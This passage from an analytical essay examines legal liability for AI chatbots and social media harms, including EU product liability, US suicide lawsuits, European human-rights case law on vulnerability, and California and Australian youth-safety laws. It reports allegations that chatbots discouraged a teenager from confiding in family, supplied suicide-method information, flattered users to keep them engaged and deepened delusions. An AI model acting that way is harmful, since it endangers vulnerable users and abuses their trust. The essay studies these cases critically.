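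Even so, she could easily lose. The company would deny that depression "typically" follows from an endless feed, citing the small average effects found in research on social media. A chatbot user faces a different obstacle, because under the directive's preamble mere information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its advice on using horseradish had injured a reader's skin. A chatbot developer could argue that the chatbot's answers are also just information. No court has settled the point, but the better reply is that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, responds to its user, and the way it responds is how the software functions.

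Manufacturers can still avoid liability if the scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. They cannot exclude liability by contract. If they are outside the EU, the victim can sue their importer or authorised representative. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, so older software stays under the 1985 rules, probably until an update changes it substantially.

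Nobody can use the directive to claim for damage to nature as such. If bad fertiliser advice killed the fish in the Mar Menor, a person whose property was damaged might be able to claim, but the lagoon could not. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, including victims of discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The chatbot cases in the United States

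Most of the court cases so far are American. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother claimed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the app's design was defective and that its makers were negligent and failed to warn parents. The defendants, who included Google, replied that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the US Constitution and that an app is not a product.

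In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The EU directive draws a similar line between software and information. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle this case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling on speech.

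*Raine v. OpenAI* deals more with what the company knew. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They say OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. They also claim that the company had earlier relaxed a rule telling ChatGPT to refuse such discussions.

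In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. There appears to have been no verdict by early December 2026.

According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the California courts have consolidated many of the suits against OpenAI in one proceeding, and private plaintiffs filed four more on 14 October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, says that one of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a survivor's claim that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

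Causation may be easier to prove in a case about bodily harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. Doctors can describe the effects of reducing such a medicine fairly precisely, which nobody can do for the effects of a conversation on a person in despair.

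### The social media trials

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies in parallel cases. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs challenge design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. State and federal judges have allowed many of these claims to continue.

The first personal injury claim reached a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since primary school and that this had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Meta blamed her troubled home life, and Google argued that YouTube was not a social network and that she had not been addicted to it.

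In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta was to pay 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. The companies disputed the verdict. The same week a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of children on its platforms. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Meta settled claims by state attorneys general in August 2026.

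The Los Angeles jurors had to decide what happened to one heavy user, based on her records and witness testimony. Their verdict therefore does not contradict research that finds small average effects, and it is not evidence that social media harms teenagers in general.

### The states against OpenAI

American states can sue without an injured plaintiff. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 for negligence, defective products, deception and public nuisance, among other things. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In the complaint, published by the Florida Attorney General, it accuses Altman personally of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". OpenAI responded that it keeps training ChatGPT to recognise acute distress and guide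 people towards real-world help, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

Eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. They cite encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and flattery meant to keep people using the product. A claim about deception has a practical advantage over one about injury, because the state can win by proving that a statement about safety was misleading, without proving why anyone died.

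California's suit of 16 November, which concerns a different danger, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The case has only just begun.

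According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI as a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something everyone shares, such as public health or safety. Courts disagree about how far this old doctrine extends. In 2017 a California appeal court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids. California law is therefore fairly favourable to Bonta, but lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas he is relying largely on risks that have yet to injure anybody. If he wins, the court could order safeguards before those risks cause injury, which the prevention-of-harm principle calls for and damages claims seldom achieve.

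### How the tests compare

All these claims turn on what someone should have foreseen and what difference it would have made.

| Claim | What the defendant had to foresee | What the claimant must show about causation |
|---|---|---|
| Against a state, under the *Osman* test | A real and immediate risk to life, usually that of an identified person | A real prospect that reasonable measures would have changed the outcome |
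| Against a company, for negligence in California | Harm of this general kind | The conduct was probably a substantial factor, and the harm would not have happened without it |
| Against a manufacturer, under the new EU directive | Nothing, though an undiscoverable defect is a defence | The defect caused the damage, which a court may presume |

OpenAI has published an estimate that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, which makes harm of this general kind foreseeable. The estimate would not satisfy *Osman* in a claim against a government, because it does not identify any particular person at risk. But a company that flags hundreds of one boy's messages knows more about his danger than any police force does, and courts can take that knowledge into account in a negligence claim.

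The same question arises when a user harms others. OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia in June 2025 because of violent content, but did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, and families have sued. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police closely resembled the *Osman* test, which limits the liability of authorities that must divide a small budget among many dangers. It is not obvious that so high a threshold should also protect a company from liability for risks that arise on its own product.

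Causation is easier to establish under the human rights test than under California negligence law. Suppose that out of 100 users in a similar crisis, ten die with the existing chatbot and seven would die with a safer one. For each of the ten, there is a 30% chance that the safer version would have saved them. That is very plausibly a "real prospect", which is enough for the human rights test. It is not enough for negligence in California, where a family must show that the death would probably not have happened otherwise. Chat records can raise the estimated chance in a particular case, which is why lawyers on both sides argue so much about what the chatbot said and when.

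Companies also argue that suicide is the person's own act and breaks the chain of causation. American courts traditionally accepted this argument, except where the person was in the defendant's care or the defendant had driven them to suicide. The argument is weaker when the product is alleged to have influenced the state of mind that led to the suicide, and weaker still when the person was a child.

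In Europe, the two kinds of claim affect each other. In *Powell v. the United Kingdom* (2000), parents who had accepted a settlement from a health authority over their son's death could no longer complain to the European Court of Human Rights about the care he had received. If Ella's parents have a realistic way to sue the app's owner, Belgium has probably done its duty to her, even if they lose the case.

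## Who counts as vulnerable, and what does that change in law?

Ella's age strengthens her legal position, both in a claim against the app's manufacturer and in a complaint against the state. An adult harmed just as badly by the same app would probably have a weaker case.

The prevention-of-harm principle provides for additional safeguards for "the vulnerable" but does not define the term. In ordinary use, people are vulnerable if their personal traits, their circumstances or their dependence on someone else make them more likely than others to suffer harm, or to suffer it severely. The Framework Convention names only children and people with disabilities, although employees and consumers can also be at a disadvantage.

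Daniel, a hypothetical 48-year-old surveyor, is healthy and has a secure income. His wife died two months ago, and he now talks to a companion chatbot most nights until two or three in the morning. Whether he counts as vulnerable depends on which account of vulnerability we accept.

### Groups, layers and everyone

Lawmakers usually define vulnerable people by listing groups, such as children, disabled people, prisoners and refugees. Daniel belongs to none of these groups, so he gets only the protection that any customer gets. With a list, a company knows in advance whom it must treat with extra care, and a court can check, for example, a person's age from a birth certificate. But lists leave out people like Daniel and include some who need no help, such as an 80-year-old retired barrister who understands what the chatbot is doing.

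In 2009, the philosopher Florencia Luna proposed an alternative in research ethics, describing vulnerability as layers that a situation can add or remove. Each layer is a disposition, like the fragility of glass, and does damage only when something triggers it. Daniel is grieving, he lives alone for the first time in 20 years, and he cannot sleep. These layers hardly matter at noon in the office, but they matter much more at two in the morning, when his friends are asleep and the app answers at once.

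Luna later added a procedure for deciding what to address first, which is to identify the layers and their triggers, then rank them, with particular attention to any layer that sets off others. For Daniel, that might be sleeplessness. It leaves him too tired to see friends, which makes him lonelier and sends him back to the app. This approach describes him far better than a list does, but a regulator cannot examine the daily lives of a million people, and a company would struggle to comply with a rule that depended on such details.

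The American legal theorist Martha Fineman argues in *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility* (2021) that vulnerability is "universal and constant", because everyone has a body that can fail and depends on other people and institutions throughout life. On this view, Daniel was vulnerable before his wife died, although his marriage and good health made this easy to overlook. One should therefore ask less about Daniel and more about the institutions around him, including why a company sells a product that becomes risky during something as predictable as bereavement.

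Fineman's account is a good argument for making ordinary products safe for people on their worst days, but it is less helpful in deciding who should see a counsellor first when there are too few. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, Fineman (2017) accepts that vulnerability takes different forms in different people, and she does not oppose remedies for particular injuries. However, the principle provides for *additional* safeguards for some people, which makes sense only if some are at greater risk than others, so Luna's account fits that wording best.

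### What vulnerability changes in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights often uses the word "vulnerable" but has never settled what it means. *The protection of vulnerable groups and individuals by the European Court* counted 557 judgments containing "vulnerable" or a related term up to January 2014, and their number increased markedly over time. Heikkilä writes that scholars often regard *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001) as the landmark. In that case, the Court said that authorities must give special consideration to the needs of Gypsies, but it ruled against the applicant, who wanted to live in a caravan on her own land.

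The standard study is *Vulnerable Groups*, an article by Lourdes Peroni and Alexandra Timmer. They drew on cases about asylum seekers, Roma, people with HIV and people under guardianship (*Forthcoming Publication on Vulnerable Groups in the Court's Case Law*, 2013). They found that the Court mostly traces a group's vulnerability to how society has treated it. For example, the Court has said that Roma became a vulnerable minority "as a result of their history" (Strasbourg Observers, 2011).

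A finding of vulnerability can lower the severity threshold for degrading treatment under Article 3. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), an Afghan asylum seeker spent months homeless in Athens with no means of meeting his basic needs. The Court found a violation, although Article 3 does not oblige states to give everyone a home (European Database of Asylum Law, *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece*). It gave weight to his being a member of a "particularly underprivileged and vulnerable population group" and to Greece's duty under EU law to house destitute asylum seekers. The strict rule against hitting people in police custody has a similar basis, since a detainee is under the officers' control and cannot leave.

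States also owe more demanding positive obligations to vulnerable people. In *A. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), an English jury had acquitted a man who beat his nine-year-old stepson with a garden cane. The Court held that the law had not adequately protected the boy, because children and other vulnerable people are entitled to effective deterrence against such treatment. In *Tarakhel v. Switzerland* (2014), it held that Switzerland could not send an Afghan couple and their six children back to Italy without individual guarantees about their care.

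*Horváth and Kiss v. Hungary* (2013) comes closest to a case about an algorithm. Hungarian authorities had used standard intelligence tests to place two Roma boys in a school for children with mental disabilities. The tests had long misclassified Roma children, so the Court held that Hungary had a positive obligation to stop past discrimination from continuing through supposedly neutral tests. A school system that replaced the tests with a predictive program would presumably have the same duty to check whom the program misclassified.

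The Court also gives states less room for their own judgment (the "margin of appreciation") when they restrict the rights of vulnerable groups. Hungary automatically took the vote from people under guardianship, including Alajos Kiss, who had manic depression. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the Court required "very weighty reasons" for restricting the rights of a group that had suffered so much discrimination, and Hungary had none that justified a blanket ban. The Strasbourg Observers blog reports that states should look for less coercive measures before they put members of some vulnerable groups in immigration detention.

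Vulnerability also affects procedure in two ways. When someone is injured or dies in custody, the government has to explain how it happened, since only its officers know (*Salman v. Turkey*, 2000). The same reasoning would fit a welfare agency that alone holds a program's records, although the Court has not extended it that far. In *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), the Court let an organisation complain about the death of a young man with HIV and severe learning disabilities, because he had no family or guardian to act for him. But the Court denied victim status to the four older women in the Swiss climate case, because belonging to a group at greater risk is not enough.

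### Is the Court consistent?

Asylum cases are the best test, because *M.S.S.* treated every asylum seeker as vulnerable by definition. Hudson, in *Asylum Marginalisation Renewed* (2024), argues that the Court has since quietly retreated, and calls this "vulnerability backsliding". In *Mahamed Jama v. Malta* (2015), for example, the judges accepted that a detained Somali woman was particularly vulnerable as an asylum seeker, but added that she was no more vulnerable than any other adult asylum seeker detained at the time. That comparison removes much of the benefit of being recognised as vulnerable, because the Court measures each asylum seeker against a group whose members are all vulnerable.

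Hudson also found judgments that hardly mentioned asylum seekers' vulnerability, and others that reworded the principle to the applicants' disadvantage. Comparing cases in this way cannot prove that the judges meant to retreat, since the facts always differ a little. But the example from Malta is hard to reconcile with *M.S.S.*

The group approach also excludes people in much the same position as those it protects. In *Khlaifia and Others v. Italy* (2016), three young Tunisians had crossed the Mediterranean in flimsy boats and were detained in Italy. They had not applied for asylum, so the Court did not consider them vulnerable in the way asylum seekers are and rejected their complaint about the detention conditions. Baumgärtel, in *On the basis of migratory vulnerability*, wants the Court to move away from group-based reasoning in migration cases.

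Other critics think the Court has gone too far. Bossuyt (2012), in *The Court of Strasbourg Acting as an Asylum Court*, wrote that the Court had lowered the threshold and was turning a civil right into a social one. This criticism has some merit, since most homeless people in Athens could not have won the case that the Afghan man won. The Court's best answer is that Greek and EU rules had left him dependent on the state, which then did nothing for months.

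The case law on vulnerability already matters for some algorithmic systems. Germany's asylum office has used software since 2017 to estimate where applicants come from by analysing recordings of their speech. The European Court of Human Rights has said that asylum seekers' vulnerability often makes it necessary to give them the benefit of the doubt about their statements. An official who disbelieved an applicant mainly because the software had matched her accent to another country would struggle to show that he had given her the benefit of the doubt.

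### When equal treatment is discrimination

The European Court of Human Rights does not always accept the defence that a program is fair because it applies one rule to everybody. Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, was convicted of a crime for refusing on religious grounds to serve in the Greek army. Greek law barred anyone convicted of a serious crime from becoming a chartered accountant, so the authorities rejected him despite his excellent exam results.

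In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the Court held that Greece was wrong to treat a man convicted of refusing military service for religious reasons like every other person with a serious conviction. It said that states also discriminate when, without good reason, they "fail to treat differently persons whose situations are significantly different" (quoted in Minority Rights Group's *Thlimmenos v Greece*, 2000). Such a refusal is no sign of dishonesty, so Greece should have made an exception to its rule.

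The Court applied this reasoning to a simple formula in *J.D. and A v. the United Kingdom* (2019). Britain had cut housing benefit for tenants with more bedrooms than they officially needed. One applicant lived in a house that the authorities had fitted with a panic room to protect her from a violent former partner. The cut was meant to encourage tenants to move, which conflicted with the panic room's purpose of letting her stay safely in her home. The Court found that the cut discriminated against her, but not against another applicant, who cared for her disabled daughter, because it thought they could move to another suitable home.

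A European government that copied Robodebt's 28-day deadline could face the same challenge. Everyone had the same deadline, but a man in a psychiatric ward is much less likely to find his old payslips in time. He could argue that the government should have made an exception for people in his position, even if its program held no data about anyone's health.

The rule is limited because Article 14, the Convention's ban on discrimination, applies only where the facts also fall within the scope of another Convention right, which in Thlimmenos was freedom of religion, as Lexploria notes. A state can also justify treating people in different situations alike, for example by showing that checking each case would cost too much. That justification weakens as software makes it cheaper to identify the people for whom a rule is unsuitable.

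### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published that same month, set out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are a reasonable indication of how regulators will read the law.

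| Condition | Ella's video feed | Daniel's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| It exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Yes, if the design takes advantage of a teenager's weaker self-control | No |
| Its aim or effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially | Plausible, if she keeps watching after she has tried to stop | Plausible, if it keeps him talking when he wants to sleep |
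| It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Disputed | Disputed |

A company can break the rule unintentionally, because it is enough that its system has the effect of distorting someone's behaviour. Regulators also need not show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, as they must under the neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques. The European Commission reasons that children and other protected people already have more difficulty making such decisions. Its examples of prohibited systems include a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky climbs and a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively.

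Vulnerability also matters when regulators assess the harm. An injury too slight to count for most adults may be significant for a child, and the Commission recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain. This recommendation helps Ella because research on how feeds affect adolescents is divided.

"Exploits" is narrower than "harms". An app that is merely hard for blind people to use does not exploit their disability, and a program that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit their poverty. In the Commission's view, however, a company exploits them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause serious harm, but fails to correct it. By that standard, the American hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs would have become harder to defend once its owners saw the research.

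Daniel falls outside the ban. The Commission accepts temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status as a "specific social or economic situation", but it excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone may experience them. It would presumably exclude grief for the same reason. If his wife's death had left him deep in debt, the ban might protect him, but only from a chatbot that exploited the debt rather than his grief.

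There is a case for drawing the line there, because a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover and needs to know whom the ban protects. But the requirement of significant harm already excludes ordinary advertising to lonely people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets both bans as meant to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions, and a recently bereaved person may find making such decisions as hard as a person in debt does.

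The only part of the Act that might still protect Daniel is the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), which protects everyone. The European Commission says the ban may cover the exploitation of loneliness, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so puts them at risk of suicide. It also says that a companion designed to seem human and engaging is lawful if it does not manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm. Most real products fall between these two examples.

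The July 2026 amendments left this gap open, although they added two further bans, which took effect on 2 December according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Consumer law may close part of the gap. Existing law protects consumers who are vulnerable through "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation on unfair commercial practices. Its new test would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgment, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, and bereavement fits that wording well.

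The proposal's detailed rules are less generous. They would ban harmful personalised prices for vulnerable consumers only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that they are vulnerable, and traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this ban is missing from the proposal's article on advertising. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

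### Can a system make someone vulnerable?

So far Daniel's vulnerability has come from his wife's death. Suppose that a year later the worst of his grief has passed, but he has stopped seeing friends and becomes anxious whenever the app is offline. The company can now hurt him by raising the price, changing the chatbot's personality or closing the service. Something like this happened in February 2023, when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play and some users described the change as losing a partner.

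The trials of friendlier chatbots make it plausible that design contributes to such attachment. But Article 5(1)(b) applies only to people who are vulnerable due to age, disability or social position, so it does not cover a dependence that the product itself produced in a healthy adult.

The European Court's cases on detainees suggest a better approach. A healthy prisoner is vulnerable because the state has locked him up, and the state therefore owes him more protection. Daniel can delete the app, so the comparison is far from exact. But it supports a modest rule that companies should take more care in changing or withdrawing a product if they deliberately make people dependent on it.

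Software can also increase the danger by identifying when someone is vulnerable. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff told an advertiser that the company could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state.

An advertisement can be more effective if it is timed to reach someone at a bad moment. Suppose Daniel has one very bad evening in ten. If he sees an advertisement for an expensive subscription, the chance that he buys it is 10% on a very bad evening and 1% on any other. An advertisement on a random evening therefore has a 1.9% chance of success (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%). If software can pick out the bad evenings, the chance rises to 10%, more than five times as high. Daniel is then more likely to make a purchase he regrets, even though he is no sadder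 than before.

The European Commission treats a hidden version of this as manipulation. Its example is a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to pay. It accepts analysing emotions openly to help customers. A companion chatbot blurs that distinction. Daniel told it himself that his wife had died, so the company did not have to infer anything in secret and could hardly deny knowing that he was vulnerable.

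Banning such inferences entirely would also do harm, since a chatbot has to detect despair before it can respond safely. How a company uses the inference matters more than the inference itself.

### Does the label do harm?

A person might be offended to be called vulnerable. Aijazi, who lectures on disasters at the University of Manchester, writes that vulnerability "is not a description; it is a decision", and that whoever makes it exercises power over the person labelled. Fineman objects that labelling particular groups vulnerable stigmatises them as lacking ability or character, and implies that everyone else is invulnerable.

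The label "vulnerable" can also be used to justify taking away people's choices. Hungary took away Alajos Kiss's right to vote, arguing that people under guardianship could not judge the consequences of their decisions. In *V.C. v. Slovakia* (2011), hospital staff sterilised a young Roma woman after getting her to sign a form while she was in labour, and the government argued that the operation had protected her health. A rule barring grieving people from companion apps would be a much milder example of the same thinking, and it could leave Daniel lonelier on nights when the app was his only company.

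Peroni and Timmer took these dangers seriously but thought the concept worth keeping if judges used it to describe a relation rather than a defect. Daniel is vulnerable in relation to a company that knows about his loss, can reach him at two in the morning and earns more the longer he stays, not because there is anything wrong with him. The Court reasoned the same way in *Alajos Kiss*, where it used the history of discrimination against disabled people to restrict what Hungary could do to them.

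This reply is convincing for Daniel and for most of the groups the Court has recognised. It is less complete for a baby or a man with advanced dementia, who would need someone else's protection in even the fairest society. Judges also do not always keep to the relational meaning, and a phrase like "vulnerable group" can easily be taken to describe the people themselves.

A court could also examine the state's prejudices instead of the applicant's weakness. According to Strasbourg Observers, the Court has reasoned explicitly about stereotypes in discrimination cases since 2012, and it demands stronger justification for measures that seem to rest on them. This approach avoids labelling the victim, and it would work against a program that assumed Roma children were slow learners. It would do little for Daniel, because nobody holds a stereotype against him.

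A law can avoid much of the paternalism by restricting the app instead of its user. A law could stop Daniel from using the app after midnight, or it could stop the app from making him feel guilty when he says goodnight. Both rules treat him as someone who might come to harm, but the second lets him choose when to stop.

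## Which extra safeguards would protect vulnerable people, and do they work?

A safeguard for a vulnerable group works only if someone can tell who belongs to the group. Daniel would have to tell an app that he is grieving, and the company behind Ella's app would have to find out that she is fifteen. Age is easier to check than grief, yet companies often fail to check it.

### Age checks

Users of the most popular AI chatbots must officially be at least 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by the non-profit Common Sense Media. Among nine-year-olds, 36% had used a chatbot or companion, as had 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds. Weekly use was less common, at 26% of those aged 9 to 12 and 47% of teenagers. These figures cover any use of AI in free time, including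 asking about football.

A company can check age by asking for a date of birth, which is free but stops hardly anyone. It can estimate age from a selfie, but in 2024 tests by the US standards agency NIST, even good software was wrong by about three years on average, so a fifteen-year-old could easily pass for eighteen. Identity documents are more accurate, but adults have to show them too, and someone has to handle and perhaps store them. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used to review disputes about age.

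The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child addressed this trade-off in its General Comment 25 (2021), on children's rights online. The committee supports robust age verification for products that children may not legally buy or use, provided the checks collect as little data as possible. It also says states should ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes and require companies to assess how their services affect children. But it regards internet access as a way for children to exercise their rights to information, expression and play, and it does not call for a general minimum age for social media. The comment is not binding, but it interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which binds every UN member except the United States.

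### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Social Media Today reported that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure does not show how many children left, because one child can have several accounts and can open new ones.

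eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the Australian online safety regulator, is more informative because it surveyed families before the law and again three months after it began. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had one said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said it had asked and got their age wrong.

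A smaller study of 408 adolescents by Australia's University of Newcastle found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). This is compatible with the regulator's figure because children can use a platform without their own account and the Newcastle study excluded 10- and 11-year-olds. Between 15% and 19% of the study's participants had used a fake account.

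Most children in the official survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing. This is weak evidence against minimum ages, because most account holders have not noticed the law, so it cannot have done much for them, and three months is a short time. One early change fits the argument that social media harms whole groups of friends. The share of children who said most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. If this continues, each child will lose less by leaving a platform.

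The ban also seemed to have drawbacks. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%. Some parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem, and some children may have started hiding their use. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, and more of them used Pinterest, but *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in their use of AI chatbots. A ban is also a real loss for a disabled or gay teenager whose closest friends are online, although most children in the survey said it had not affected them.

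The law's future depends on enforcement. The regulator, eSafety, said in its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that it cannot simply issue fines and must prove systemic failures in court. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026) reports that the government has doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given the regulator power to demand internal company documents. Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) reports that the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in October.

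California took a different approach in a law its governor signed in September 2026, which lets platforms either keep under-16s out or switch off "addictive" features for them, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Ella could keep her video app if it stopped showing her an endless stream of clips. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Whether it does will depend on how many platforms think it is worth making a separate version for young users.

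### Limits on companion chatbots

California's first companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, to remind them every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable steps against sexual images. A company can avoid all of these duties by not finding out who is a minor.

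A second law, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, closes that gap. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the signed version. From July 2027, a chatbot open to children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, send no push notifications, and not carry over memories of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks or claiming to have feelings. Independent auditors will check compliance, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

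Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's duties towards minors, apparently from January 2027. Its own main duties begin six months later, so in between California may protect children less than it does now.

Nobody has tested the new limits, and the results of other time limits are discouraging. In 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could extend it by typing a passcode. Internal documents made public in a Kentucky lawsuit show that the limit reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. China set stricter limits in 2019 on how long minors could play online games, but David Zendle and colleagues (2023) found no fall in heavy gaming afterwards. Their data did not distinguish children from adults, however.

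The Californian limit is stricter than TikTok's because the child cannot lift it. But it covers only one company's chatbots, so a determined child can switch to another company's. It will also leave most children unaffected, because those in the Common Sense Media survey who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it. That is reasonable for a rule meant to limit heavy use. The clause on time limits has no exception for a child in distress, so a company will have to plan for sessions that run out while a child needs help.

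The rules on flattery and guilt have better support, because trials of friendly and flattering chatbots showed that these designs affect users' attachment and their satisfaction with other people, at least in adults. Restricting such designs also takes little away from users, since a child can still get help with homework or talk about a bad day. The burden falls more on companies. The California State Assembly recorded trade associations' objection that the bill was too prescriptive and a start-up group's objection that the costs would fall disproportionately on small firms.

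### People in a mental health crisis

SB 243 protects adults by barring companion chatbots from operating in California unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York has a similar law, but the EU has no comparable rule in force.

The software must detect the danger before it can refer someone. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a specialised filter on a set of messages, about one in seven of which concerned suicide. The filter detected 96.7% of those, missing 4, and correctly passed 97.8% of the others, with 17 false alarms.

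Such messages are far rarer in ordinary use, so most of the same filter's alarms would be false. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a chatbot with 100,000 weekly users would have 150 who show these signs. The filter would catch 145 of them and miss 5, but it would also flag about 2,200 users who showed no such signs.

The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Showing a helpline number to 2,200 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, and worth it to reach the 145 who do. Sending the police to their homes would frighten many of them and endanger some. Adam's Law follows this logic and requires stronger steps only when the company finds a "credible and imminent threat" to a child. Lecher writes that companies must then alert the parents, but the statute lets them connect the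 child directly to a crisis line instead, which matters when the parents are the reason for the crisis.

Unaided, general chatbots are much worse than specialised filters at detecting danger. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), the best of four models detected 45% of crisis signals and the worst 12%. When people only hinted at suicide, the best model detected it 31% of the time. The scores are provisional and were assigned by another AI model, and newer chatbots have replaced the ones tested. Still, the result is a good reason to run a separate filter beside the chatbot instead of relying on the chatbot alone.

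AI models seem fairly consistent when they only have to detect a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models agreed on whether a crisis was present in 93% of 3,000 items, though they often disagreed about how well a chatbot had responded. The same work produced a small program that a company can run on its own computers, without sending private conversations to an outside firm. The program caught 92% of crises and erred towards false alarms.

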